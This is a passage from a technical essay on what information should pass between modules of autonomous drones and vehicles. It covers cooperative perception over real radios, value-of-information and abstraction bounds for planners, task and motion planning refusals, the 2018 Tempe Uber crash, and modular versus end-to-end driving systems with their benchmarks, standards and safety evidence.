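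Object lists avoid this, and standards bodies have already defined messages for them. *CERF* (2026) describes a system that shares detection results. It reports accuracy comparable to feature sharing with 95% less traffic, and new kinds of vehicle can join without retraining. But *Fusion or Confusion?* (2026) reports that object lists can introduce ghost objects even when the shared data is accurate.

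### Performance over real radios

Many of these comparisons assume that every message arrives at once. Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *CooperScene*, equipped three cars and a roadside unit with commercial radios and measured what the radios could carry. They then compared six methods on an imaginary unlimited network and at the measured speeds. These scores require only 50% overlap:

| Method | Megabytes per frame, from three partners | Delivery time | Score, unlimited network | Score, real radio |
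|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 | 107 s | 75% | 23% |
| CoBEVT | 1.5 | 12.4 s | 75% | 50% |
| V2VAM | 1.3 | 11.3 s | 78% | 54% |
| V2X-ViT | 1.0 | 10.0 s | 74% | 52% |
| ERMVP | 1.0 | 5.2 s | 81% | 56% |
| CoSDH | 0.18 | 0.9 s | 73% | 61% |

CoSDH had the lowest score on the unlimited network and the highest over the radio. A car on its own scored between 18% and 24%, so V2VNet gained almost nothing from three partners whose data arrived nearly two minutes late. V2VNet did better with one partner, because each additional sender competed for the same channel.

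Even CoSDH's 0.9-second delay is too long for emergencies, since a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 12 metres in that time. The delivery time implies a data rate of roughly 1.6 megabits a second, far below the 27 that Xu and colleagues had assumed. At that rate, one of Yazgan and colleagues' messages would take about 9 milliseconds, before any overhead. But when Wu and colleagues cut the data to less than the radio's capacity, lost packets and delays still reduced accuracy.

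Drones can send even less. *Preliminary Experimental Results of Context-Aware Teams of Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Martinez-Lorenzo, Hudack and colleagues, 2021) describes flights of ten drones that analysed their sensor data on board and updated a list of targets five times a second. They sent messages within a group only about once every 100 seconds, and messages that changed the whole team's strategy about once every 200. In one test, three drones were supposed to take off when another drone reported that a person had left a car, but only one did. The researchers noticed packet loss, among other problems, but did not establish that it caused this failure. Sending so few messages leaves room to repeat the important ones, as the survey drone's mission planner can do with its goal.

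### Inside one computer

Bandwidth is a much weaker reason to restrict messages between modules on the same computer. *FastCycle* (Testouri, Elghazaly and Frank, 2022) timed 4-megabyte messages between parts of an automated driving system. Its framework gives the receiver a pointer to the data in memory, so nothing needs copying. Passing a message this way took 0.29 milliseconds on average, less than 1% of the time between frames at 30 frames per second. Sending the message between separate processes in Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2) took 3.6 milliseconds.

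The faster method depends on running all the modules inside one process, where a crash in one module can bring down the others. A designer who needs partitions may therefore have to accept some of the extra delay. Even when memory is fast, a small interface also gives engineers fewer signals to analyse.

The saving matters most on radio links, vehicle buses and links to spacecraft. At 32 kilobits a second, a plausible rate for a distant spacecraft, a list of 50 obstacles takes 0.8 seconds to send. One second of the drone's video would take more than two and a half minutes to send if compressed and about 13 hours if uncompressed.

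## What a high-level planner loses and how interfaces can return it

Short messages suit slow links and make safety analysis easier, but a planner may choose badly because it never received a useful detail. If designers can list the planner's options and estimate the relevant probabilities, they can calculate how much worse its decisions are without that detail and decide whether to include it in the interface.

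### The cost of hiding one bit

Suppose the survey drone can reach the far corner of the quarry by two routes. Route A crosses open ground and uses 10 units of energy in calm air but 40 in wind. Route B follows a sheltered wall and always uses 18. The wind blows on 20% of flights.

Without wind data, the planner has to compare averages. Route A uses 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 units on average, which is less than Route B's 18, so the planner always takes A. If the interface includes one more bit, for windy or calm, the planner can take A in calm air and B in wind. The average then falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 18 = 11.6 units per flight, which is 4.4 fewer than without the bit.

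The loss is larger if the battery holds only 30 units. Route A could then drain the battery, so a planner without wind data has to take route B every time, at 18 units. The informed planner still averages 11.6 because it never flies A in wind. Hiding the bit therefore uses 6.4 more units on average.

In general, the value of a piece of information is

(lowest average cost with one choice for all conditions) − (average of the lowest cost in each condition)

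The value of the information is never negative for a planner that uses it perfectly, though a learned planner may do worse with more data, as the air-combat commander did. The value is zero if the same option is best in every condition. For example, if route B cost 45 units, the planner should take A even in wind. With no battery limit, the bit is worth most, 4.8 units, when route B costs 16 and the two routes look equally good on average. Designers choosing what to reveal should therefore look for decisions where the options are nearly equal.

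### When a summary is enough

An abstraction replaces each detailed state of the world with a summary. It is sufficient for a decision if, for every summary, the same action is best in all the detailed states that share that summary. A planner that receives only the summary then chooses as well as one that receives the detailed state.

Suppose route A uses 10 units plus 5 for every metre per second of wind, so the 40 units correspond to a wind of 6 metres per second. Route A uses fewer units than B when the wind is below 1.6 metres per second. To choose between them, the planner needs only one bit, indicating whether the wind is above or below that speed, rather than the exact wind speed.

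But the smallest sufficient message may not make a stable interface. If a new crane forces route B into a detour that costs 25 units, the threshold moves to 3 metres per second. In a wind of 2 metres per second, the old bit still selects route B, although route A would cost 20. The module that measures the wind would have to change because a route changed. Sending the wind speed takes a few more bits, but it keeps the planner's costs out of the sensor software.

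Few summaries are exactly sufficient, so it helps to know how much reward a planner can lose by using a rough one. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) proves a limit on this loss for Markov decision processes, a standard model of repeated decisions in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards.

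Suppose a summary merges states only if their Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. The planner finds the best policy for the merged problem, in which each merged state has a weighted average of its members' rewards and transitions. If the planner then uses that policy in the real world, its loss from any starting state is limited:

loss of value ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

If ε is zero, the planner loses nothing. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible total reward is 1/(1 − γ) = 10, and ε = 0.01 allows a loss of up to 2, or a fifth of that maximum. At ε = 0.05, the limit on the loss reaches 10, so it no longer guarantees any reward. With γ = 0.99, where the distant future matters more, this happens at ε = 0.005.

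The condition is also hard to check, because computing exact Q-values means solving the detailed problem that the summary was supposed to avoid. Engineers could instead compare the states' rewards and transition probabilities directly. Abel and colleagues prove a limit on the loss in that case, but it grows with the number of states. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.9, it guarantees nothing once ε exceeds about 0.000006.

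The two routes show how pessimistic the first limit can be. If each flight is scored as 1 − energy/40 and the choice is a single decision (γ = 0), Route A scores 0.75 in calm air and 0 in wind. Merging the two conditions then gives ε = 0.75 and a limit of 1.5, although no loss can exceed 1. The actual loss is 0.55 on a windy flight and 0.11 on average. The theorem is more useful for deciding which states are safe to merge than for providing a figure for a safety case. It also concerns expected reward, so it cannot show that the battery never runs out.

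### Plans that cannot be carried out

A missing detail can also make an abstract plan impossible to carry out. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, named the condition that prevents this. A hierarchy has the property if, whenever a problem has a detailed solution, every abstract plan can be filled in to produce one. The planner then never has to go back and choose a different abstract plan. On the drone, this would mean the route planner can find a safe path for any order of strips the mission planner chooses.

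The property often fails in robotics. *Combined Task and Motion Planning Through an Extensible Planner-Independent Interface Layer* (Srivastava, Fang and colleagues) gives a small example with a gripper and two blocks. The task is to put block 1 in a marked region. The high-level planner works with facts such as "the gripper is empty" and produces a sensible plan to pick up block 1 and then put it down in the region. But block 2 obstructs every path to block 1, so the robot cannot carry out the first step. The plan is still valid in the planner's description of the world because that description contains no geometry.

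Downward refinement requires each abstract action to work from every detailed state that fits its description. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) notes that designers can rarely guarantee this in actual planning problems. Abstractions that a robot learns for itself typically lose critical geometric information, so *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022) requires only that each abstract action work from at least one such state.

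Without the downward refinement property, the planner may have to try many abstract plans. Bacchus and Yang's *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* models the search as a tree with several levels of detail. Each plan has B possible refinements at the next level, and each plan can be refined further with probability p. If p is close to 1, the planner rarely has to backtrack. Search is also fast if p is below 1/B, because most bad plans fail almost at once. Between these values, many plans survive for several levels before they fail. With B = 10 and p = 0.5, about five of each plan's ten refinements can be refined further, so every added level multiplies the wasted search by about five. Bacchus and Yang (1992) report in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* that abstraction may not save any time in this range.

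The model also suggests first revealing the details most likely to block a plan. Search usually goes faster if the planner finds these obstacles near the top of the hierarchy, before it has put much effort into the plan. The drone's mission planner should therefore check the battery before the route planner works out every turn.

Some designers can choose a machine that fits the abstraction. In *Hybrid Control from Scratch*, Liendro and Zudaire (2020) started with the planner and designed a surveillance robot to suit it. The planner divides a floor of about two metres by three into squares and directs the robot from one square to the next. They chose a two-wheeled robot because it can make any such move by turning on the spot and then driving straight ahead. A car-like robot would have needed curved paths and possibly repeated replanning. They also ruled out diagonal moves, which could take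 the robot through the corner of a forbidden square. A safety engineer then has one main claim to prove about motion, which is that the robot stays within the two squares involved in each move.

### Refusals with reasons

When designers cannot make every plan feasible, the lower layer can reject a plan and report why. In Srivastava and colleagues' system, an interface layer sits between an ordinary task planner and an ordinary motion planner. The task planner uses names such as "a grasping pose for block 1" in place of coordinates. The interface layer tries different coordinates for each name and calls the motion planner to find a path. If every attempt fails, it identifies the object that was in the way in one of them and adds a fact to the task planner's description, such as "block 2 obstructs block 1". The task planner then produces a new plan that moves block 2 first.

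Srivastava and colleagues tested the system on simulated tables crowded with objects, where the robot had to pick up one target. It solved all 100 random problems with 15 objects within the ten-minute limit, but only 63% of those with 40. They prove that the method finds a solution if one exists among the poses it can try, provided that the motion planner always finishes, no action leads to a dead end, and no action creates a new obstruction. The crowded tables break the last condition because an object the robot puts down may block something else.

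The motion level can also reject a plan without giving a reason. In *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026), a robot has to see the coloured side of a block, which it can do only after picking the block up. In one test, the task planner's rules omit this requirement, so in most of its plans the robot looks at the block without grasping it. The motion level assigns those plans an infinite cost, and the search eventually settles on plans that grasp the block first. With enough search, the final plan is as good as when the rule is included. The two levels need no shared vocabulary to communicate an infinite cost, but the planner has to discover by trial what it could have learned directly from a reason.

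Another approach is to predict refusals. In *Using VLM Reasoning to Constrain Task and Motion Planning*, Yan, Mengdibayev and colleagues (2025) show a vision-language model a picture and description of an example scene, and the model writes rules to exclude plans likely to fail, such as picking an object from a closed container. In a task with blocks on a shelf, rules from a single prompt about a three-block problem carried over to all 30 test problems, which had up to eight blocks. The method avoided failed refinements and planned faster than the systems that learn from each failure, though the planning times leave out the time the model took to write the rules.

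The safety analysis needs to treat such answers differently depending on how they can be wrong. If the motion planner wrongly accepts a path, the robot may hit something, so a protective function should still check the path before the robot follows it. A wrong refusal usually only delays the robot, but it could be dangerous if the refused action is the drone's flight home. Refusals are also not fully reliable, because a planner that samples positions at random may report failure when a path exists. A mistaken rule from the vision-language model can likewise exclude a good plan, but the motion planner still has to find a feasible path for any plan that remains.

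### Detail on request

Srivastava and colleagues' interface fetches geometric facts only after a plan fails, instead of giving the task planner all of them in advance. They estimate that even a flat world with five objects and ten sample points along each axis would need almost 50,000 facts about what obstructs what. For one arm and the base of a real robot, the number would be about 10¹¹.

The drone could use the same arrangement for wind. Its mission planner would normally receive only the remaining flight time, but could request the expected energy use for a particular strip when two possible orders of strips are close. The module that supplies the estimate can keep its wind model hidden, but its estimates must be correct for every strip the planner might request, so engineers have to test it over that whole range.

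Requests also bring back the problem of modules that wait for one another. If each answer takes 50 milliseconds and the planner compares 40 orders one at a time, it waits two seconds, during which the drone flies 24 metres. Engineers need to limit the number of requests and define a safe default for when no answer arrives. The protective function should never depend on these requests. An answer may also become outdated, for example if a crane swings across a path after the motion planner has approved it.

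### A guaranteed distance from the path

Instead of checking whether each plan is feasible, a lower layer can provide a guarantee that covers many plans in advance. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) addresses a common mismatch between planners and vehicles. To plan quickly, the planner uses a simplified model of the vehicle, such as a point that can change direction instantly. The real vehicle has to tilt and accelerate, so it strays from the planned path.

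Before the mission, FaSTrack computes the largest possible gap between the simplified model and the real vehicle, assuming the planner's worst permitted manoeuvres and the worst disturbances the engineers allow for. It also produces a controller that keeps the vehicle within that distance. The planner can then enlarge every obstacle by that amount. In the first demonstration, a simulated quadrotor described by ten variables followed a three-dimensional path from a planner that explored the space by growing random branches. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) later demonstrated the method with three planners, each paired with different models.

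This interface is small and has a precise meaning. The planner needs one distance and the limits of the simplified model, and the vehicle's detailed dynamics can stay hidden. The computation does not depend on a map, so engineers do not have to repeat it for each new quarry.

A single worst-case distance can make the planner reject usable routes, though. Suppose the drone's controller guarantees to stay within five metres of the path at 12 metres per second. The planner has to reject a gap eight metres wide and 60 metres long, because it leaves only four metres on either side, and take a 600-metre, 50-second detour. If the interface also gave the limit at 4 metres per second, which is two metres, the drone could slow down and fly through the gap in 15 seconds.

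Engineers who rely on the guarantee have to justify the vehicle model, maximum wind and position error it is based on. They also have to show that the planner stays within the simplified model. If the planner commands 15 metres per second when the distance was calculated for at most 12, the distance is no longer guaranteed. A heavier camera could also invalidate the guarantee.

### Uncertainty in the message

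The wind bit made the drone more efficient, but it also made safety depend on the wind sensor. With a 30-unit battery and no wind data, the planner always takes route B and never runs out. With the bit, it takes route A whenever the report is "calm". If the sensor misses the wind on 5% of windy flights, 0.2 × 5% = 1% of all flights take route A in wind and need 40 units from a 30-unit battery. The average energy rises only from 11.6 to about 11.8 units, so an engineer who looked only at the average would hardly notice the problem.

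The module could send a probability instead. If the chance of wind is p, route A uses 10 + 30p units on average, so it beats route B when p is below about 27%. With the smaller battery, the planner should take A only if p is below the risk the safety case allows, perhaps 1 in 10,000. The probability also has to be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the flights with a reported 10% chance of wind turn out windy.

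*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a learned perception module sends a label such as "pedestrian", it should also send the uncertainty, the evidence for the label, the time and place for which the label holds, and the conditions in which the module is reliable. If those conditions fail, the module should report "unknown" or a degraded status. The paper is a research agenda, so these are recommendations rather than tested results.

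Zheng and colleagues suggest putting statistical error limits into contracts, including limits from conformal prediction. In this method, engineers record the module's errors in test cases, rank them, and choose a limit from the list. With 99 test errors, the 90th smallest gives a limit that the next error will stay within at least 90% of the time, provided that the new case comes from the same conditions as the tests. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the method needs at least 9,999 test cases. The basic guarantee is an average over all conditions, so the drone's position error could stay within its limit 90% of the time overall and still exceed it most of the time beside the quarry wall. Limits that vary with the situation are useful for this reason.

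### What the drone can still do after a fault

In the drone's restricted design, the flight controller can report that the drone is "unfit to continue", but not what the drone can still do. The A-7E's restricted interfaces passed on details of broken hardware, but a planner has more use for a fault's effect than for its cause. If a motor overheats, the planner needs the new limits on speed, climb and turning, but the interface can still hide the motor's temperature.

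Those limits matter even if the drone only has to fly home. At 960 metres from home, the protective function turns the drone back when four minutes of battery remain, based on a speed of 8 metres per second. If the fault cuts that speed to 5 metres per second, the flight home takes 192 seconds. With a minute for landing, the drone needs 252 seconds but has only 240, so the battery runs out before it finishes landing, despite the one-minute reserve. If the message included the new speed, the protective function would turn the drone back when 312 seconds remain.

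*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where satellite positioning does not work. If the drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land safely. A high-level planner that received only the status "fault" could not determine whether the drone can still do this. The drone may have lost only contact with its operator, or it may also have lost the ability to measure its distance from the walls.

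Sending the survey drone's speed, climb and turning limits to both the route planner and the protective function adds six signals to the interface and 30 questions to the 75 already in the failure analysis. Engineers also have to show that the drone detects the fault in time and never reports more ability than it has. Reporting too little ability is safer but not harmless, because the route planner might reject a route home over a ridge that the drone could climb over.

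### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second), with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

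The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
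| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted each classified object's path by combining its earlier positions with a likely goal, such as following its lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object in the "other" class had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The sensors had tracked the woman across the road for several seconds, but each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier movement to predict her path.

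A planner cannot predict an object's path from only its class and current position. A cyclist riding along a lane and a person pushing a bicycle across it can have the same class and position, yet the car may have to brake for only one of them. Keeping earlier positions would distinguish the two cases, even if the class was uncertain. Sending a probability for each class could also show when a label is unreliable. Some newer driving systems pass learned features between perception and planning instead of fixed labels, which may preserve more of this information.

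The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within these limits, a full stop from 20 metres per second takes about 42 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction within about 3.5 seconds of the first detection would therefore have let the car stop normally, but the software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for such a stop.

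Keeping the history might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from their movement, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

Other design decisions affected what happened after the software recognised the danger. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second, without alerting the operator, before responding to an emergency. If its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. A better message from perception at that point would not have changed this response.

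Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between the two systems' commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

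The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than the discarded history. It found that she was distracted by a video streaming on her phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It included the software's failure to classify the pedestrian and predict her path under poor risk assessment, as a limitation whose risk Uber had not managed. It listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as further factors.

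After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. It also added crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal, removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started to brake more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, and because it had changed several parts of the software at once, the result does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions.

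## Modular and end-to-end driving systems compared

In the Tempe crash, Uber's software stopped using the pedestrian's earlier movement each time it changed her classification. Engineers can fix such a loss by making the software keep the missing information, or they can drop the fixed formats and let a neural network learn what to pass between parts of the driving software. A system trained as a whole in this way, from sensor data to planned motion, is called end-to-end. It may lose less information, but it gives engineers fewer places to check what it is doing.

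### A modular driving system

*One Stack to Rule them All* (Ochs, Doll and colleagues, 2024) describes modular software that drives small shuttle buses and several passenger cars. Its interfaces are fixed, and the researchers can replace any module behind them.

| Module | What it passes on |
|---|---|
| Localisation | The vehicle's position and speed |
| Perception and prediction | A grid showing which ground is occupied; a list of obstacles with position, size, class and predicted positions |
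| Planning | Evenly spaced points along a path, each with heading, curvature, speed and acceleration; a time stamp and a serial number |
| Guards | The same path, with braking speeds in place of the planned ones if the path breaks a constraint |
| Control | Steering and speed commands |
| Every module | A status: OK, WARN, ERROR or STALE |

The guards are a small protective function. They start in the braking state and release the vehicle only when they detect no violation.

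Fixed interfaces make experiments easy to interpret. If engineers replace only the obstacle detector, any change in the driving comes from the detector. In *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (Ulbrich, Reschka and colleagues, 2017), the perception modules describe the scene without reference to where the car is going, and the planning modules pick out what matters for the journey. Earlier tests of perception therefore remain valid when the destination changes.

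The formats also lose information. On the shuttles, the tracking software deletes slow or stationary objects from the obstacle list because the grid already contains them. The planner may then receive a pedestrian waiting at the kerb as a patch of occupied ground, with no class or predicted movement. Engineers could keep pedestrians on the list, but they would have to anticipate the problem. Teslarati reported a similar example from Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, who said that whether an animal on the road intends to cross or stay put is hard to express in hand-written code.

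### Modules that learn together

One alternative keeps the modules but replaces the lists passed between them with learned features, like those that cooperating cars can exchange. During training, the software compares the planned path with a good one, then works backwards through the modules, adjusting each one to reduce the error. A detector trained alone may treat a 30-centimetre mistake the same whether it concerns a distant parked car or a cyclist ahead. If the detector is trained with the planner, the mistake about the cyclist counts for more because it makes more of the planned paths worse.

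The best-known early example is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). It has modules for tracking, mapping, predicting movement, predicting occupied space and planning. Each still produces output that a person can read, but the modules also pass learned features to one another.

This gives up some of the independence that information hiding provides, because retraining one module can force the others to learn again.

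A second alternative is a single network that takes in sensor data and produces a path or commands, with no required intermediate outputs. Engineers can still train it to detect objects or lanes, but the driving need not depend on those detections. The third alternative puts a separate safety layer after a learned driving system, as in the Simplex design. These choices can be combined, since a safety layer can check the output of either jointly trained modules or a single network.

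### Tests that replay recorded driving

Hu, Yang and colleagues tested UniAD on nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. The system receives the sensor data and proposes a path for the next three seconds, but it never drives the car. The test measures how far the proposed path lies from the one the human driver took, and how often that path runs into the recorded position of another road user.

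UniAD's average error was 1.03 metres, against 2.11 for an earlier camera-based system, and its collision rate was 0.31%, against 0.71%. A separate comparison in the same paper is more relevant to interfaces. When the modules shared an image-processing network but passed nothing to one another, 0.94% of the paths led to a collision, compared with 0.43% when they passed features to one another.

Replay scores soon proved to be a poor measure of driving ability. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a small network that received no images. Its only inputs were the car's recent motion and a simple command such as "turn left", yet its average distance from the human path was about 20% smaller than that of earlier systems. Most of the recordings show a car going straight ahead, so predicting that it will continue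 as before is usually accurate.

Replay also hides errors that build up. A planner that drifts 10 centimetres to the left every half-second will be two metres off its path after 10 seconds. In a replay, each new test starts from where the human driver was, so the drift never accumulates.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) measured how much planners' scores can differ between the two kinds of test in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. All their planners received the same kind of object list. A learned planner scored 86 out of 100 for matching recorded human paths but only 54 when it drove among simulated traffic that reacted to it. A planner based on hand-written rules scored 42 on the first test and 92 on the second.

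### Tests in which the vehicle drives

Bench2Drive, which Jia, Yang and colleagues published in 2024, uses the CARLA driving simulator. Each system drives 220 short routes that cover 44 kinds of situation, such as another car cutting in. It succeeds on a route if it reaches the end in time without a traffic violation. Jia, Yang and colleagues also measured each system's error in replay:

| System | Average error in replay | Routes driven successfully |
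|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP (the network without images) | 3.64 m | 0% |
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 16% |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 30% |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 33% |

UniAD had the smallest error in replay but succeeded on about half as many routes as TCP, a simpler network without UniAD's chain of modules. This does not show that the chain was a mistake, because TCP and DriveAdapter, unlike UniAD, had learned partly from the internal features of an expert program with perfect information about the traffic.

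Scores then rose quickly. Bench2Drive also gives a driving score out of 100, which combines progress along the route with penalties for violations. UniAD scored 46. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached 85 with *SimLingo*, a single vision-language model that drives from camera images. The program that supplied its training examples scored 97 using hand-written rules, but it reads the position of every road user directly from the simulator. In simulation, then, a conventional planner can drive very well from an accurate list of objects, but a real perception system has to produce that list from sensor data.

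*LEAD*, by Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), is closer to a test of what information a driver needs. They noticed that expert programs in the simulator had data on vehicles hidden from the learner's sensors, so the learner was being trained to copy decisions based on information it lacked. The learner also received its route as a single target point, which did not make the intended path clear. After they narrowed these gaps, their system scored 95. The improvement came partly from hiding information from the expert and partly from giving the learner more.

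Only a test in which the vehicle's actions change the scene can show that a richer interface improves driving. The test would also have to vary the interface while keeping the training data, sensors and expert the same. UniAD, SimLingo and LEAD differ in all of these, so their scores are a much better measure of progress in the field than of the value of learned features.

### What developers describe

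Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large learned components that are connected by learned features and trained together. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, a vision-language model, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. The system also outputs explicit representations of objects, their attributes and the road layout, which Waymo uses to check paths, run simulations and grade the driving.

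Waymo's driving system used to have many more separate modules. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) dismissed that approach as "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale, and also rejected a single black box. A separate layer on the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can stop the car from following it.

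Unlike the short, provable program in the Simplex design, this layer itself uses AI. The component that generates Waymo's paths also generates signals for validating them, so the plan and the check may share some mistakes.

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to car makers, keeps more of the traditional division. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, with several kinds of sensor backing one another up. The company's RSS rules for keeping safe distances are formulas that no network has to learn.

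For decisions with more than two possible answers, such as where the lane runs, Mobileye uses three subsystems. The primary produces an answer, the guardian checks whether it is valid, and if the guardian rejects it, the system uses the fallback's answer. The result can be wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, the combination fails at most about three times in a million. Any shared cause of failure, such as fog, raises that rate.

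NVIDIA sells computers and software to other developers. Its design runs an end-to-end driver in parallel with a conventional safety system, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* (2026). NVIDIA says the safety system has its own perception and rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking and collision warning. A hypervisor serves as a partitioning kernel and keeps failures from reaching the vehicle's controls. Another layer hides the differences between sensors so that a new sensor does not force changes throughout the software. Parnas's group gave the A-7E a hardware-hiding module for the same purpose. NVIDIA thus keeps fixed interfaces around the network even though it promotes end-to-end driving.

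The British company Wayve uses one large network to turn sensor input into motion. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the company could not simply add data and hope that hallucinations would disappear. The architecture has to be functionally safe and support a safety case about the car's behaviour.

Tesla also uses one network. Elluswamy argued in October 2025 that splitting a system into perception, prediction and planning makes it cumbersome and limits it, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). Engineers can still get readable outputs from the network. These outputs help them find faults but "don't drive the car", according to Merritt's summary of a talk by Elluswamy.

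| Developer | From sensors to motion | Available for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Large components trained together, joined by learned features | Objects, attributes and road layout; a separate layer checks each path |
| Mobileye | Separate sensing, planning and acting | The output of each stage; duplicate subsystems; RSS rules |
| NVIDIA | An end-to-end driver beside a conventional system | The conventional system's perception and braking functions |
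| Wayve | One network | The behaviour of the whole car, through a safety case |
| Tesla | One network | Occupied space, road edges, objects, signs and traffic lights, on request |

Tesla's outputs must be interpreted more carefully as safety evidence than Waymo's or Mobileye's. If the network's output correctly includes a cyclist, an engineer still has to show that the part of the network that steers used the same information. In a modular system, the planner's only source is the list of detected objects, so a correct list is evidence of what the planner received.

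These accounts come from companies with products to sell. The companies agree on more than the public debate suggests. None of them relies on a network that nobody can inspect, and Waymo and NVIDIA both put separate checks around a learned driving model.

### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

Four standards bear on these designs, and they ask different questions.

ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. It ranks safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. As Ulbrich and colleagues note, it also asks for modular designs with "precisely defined interfaces" and no unnecessary complexity. If software of different ranks shares a computer, the developer must either build all of it to the highest of those ranks or show freedom from interference, meaning that a failure in one element cannot spread to another and break a safety requirement. A partition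 can separate a neural network from other software, but it cannot separate functions inside the network, where training to improve the reading of signs may also change how the car responds to pedestrians.

The standard also lets developers divide a requirement between elements that are sufficiently independent. Developers could assign an ASIL D requirement entirely to a safety layer, so that the learned driver needs only ordinary quality management. This is more permissive than the aviation practice described earlier, under which the planner cannot drop below level C. But a safety layer that gets its list of objects from the driver's own network would probably not be independent enough.

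ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that has no fault and works as its designers intended. One example is a prediction module that assigns no goal to pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Developers have to look for situations that could expose such weaknesses, reduce the risk from those they know about, and argue that few unknown ones remain. Modules help with this search because engineers can consider what each one might get wrong, whereas with a single network they have to find weaknesses mostly by observing how the car behaves.

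ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to AI in vehicles. It requires safety requirements for the learned parts, evidence that the training and test data are suitable, and an argument connecting the evidence to the requirements. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the complete autonomous vehicle. It prescribes no particular architecture or test, but the developer must choose measurements that would show, while the vehicle is in service, whether part of the safety argument is false.

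An end-to-end system can therefore have a safety case, but the case needs different evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that arguments based on understanding each component cannot fully apply to large neural networks, whose abilities developers discover only after training. They discuss AI in general, and their point applies as much to a large learned perception module as to a complete learned driver. Developers of either must rely more on statistics from testing and from vehicles in service.

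### Evidence from 271 million miles

Waymo has published the most evidence of this kind. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over that distance, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo gives the rates as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, or about 180 crashes compared with about 1,020 over the same distance. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

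The reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169.

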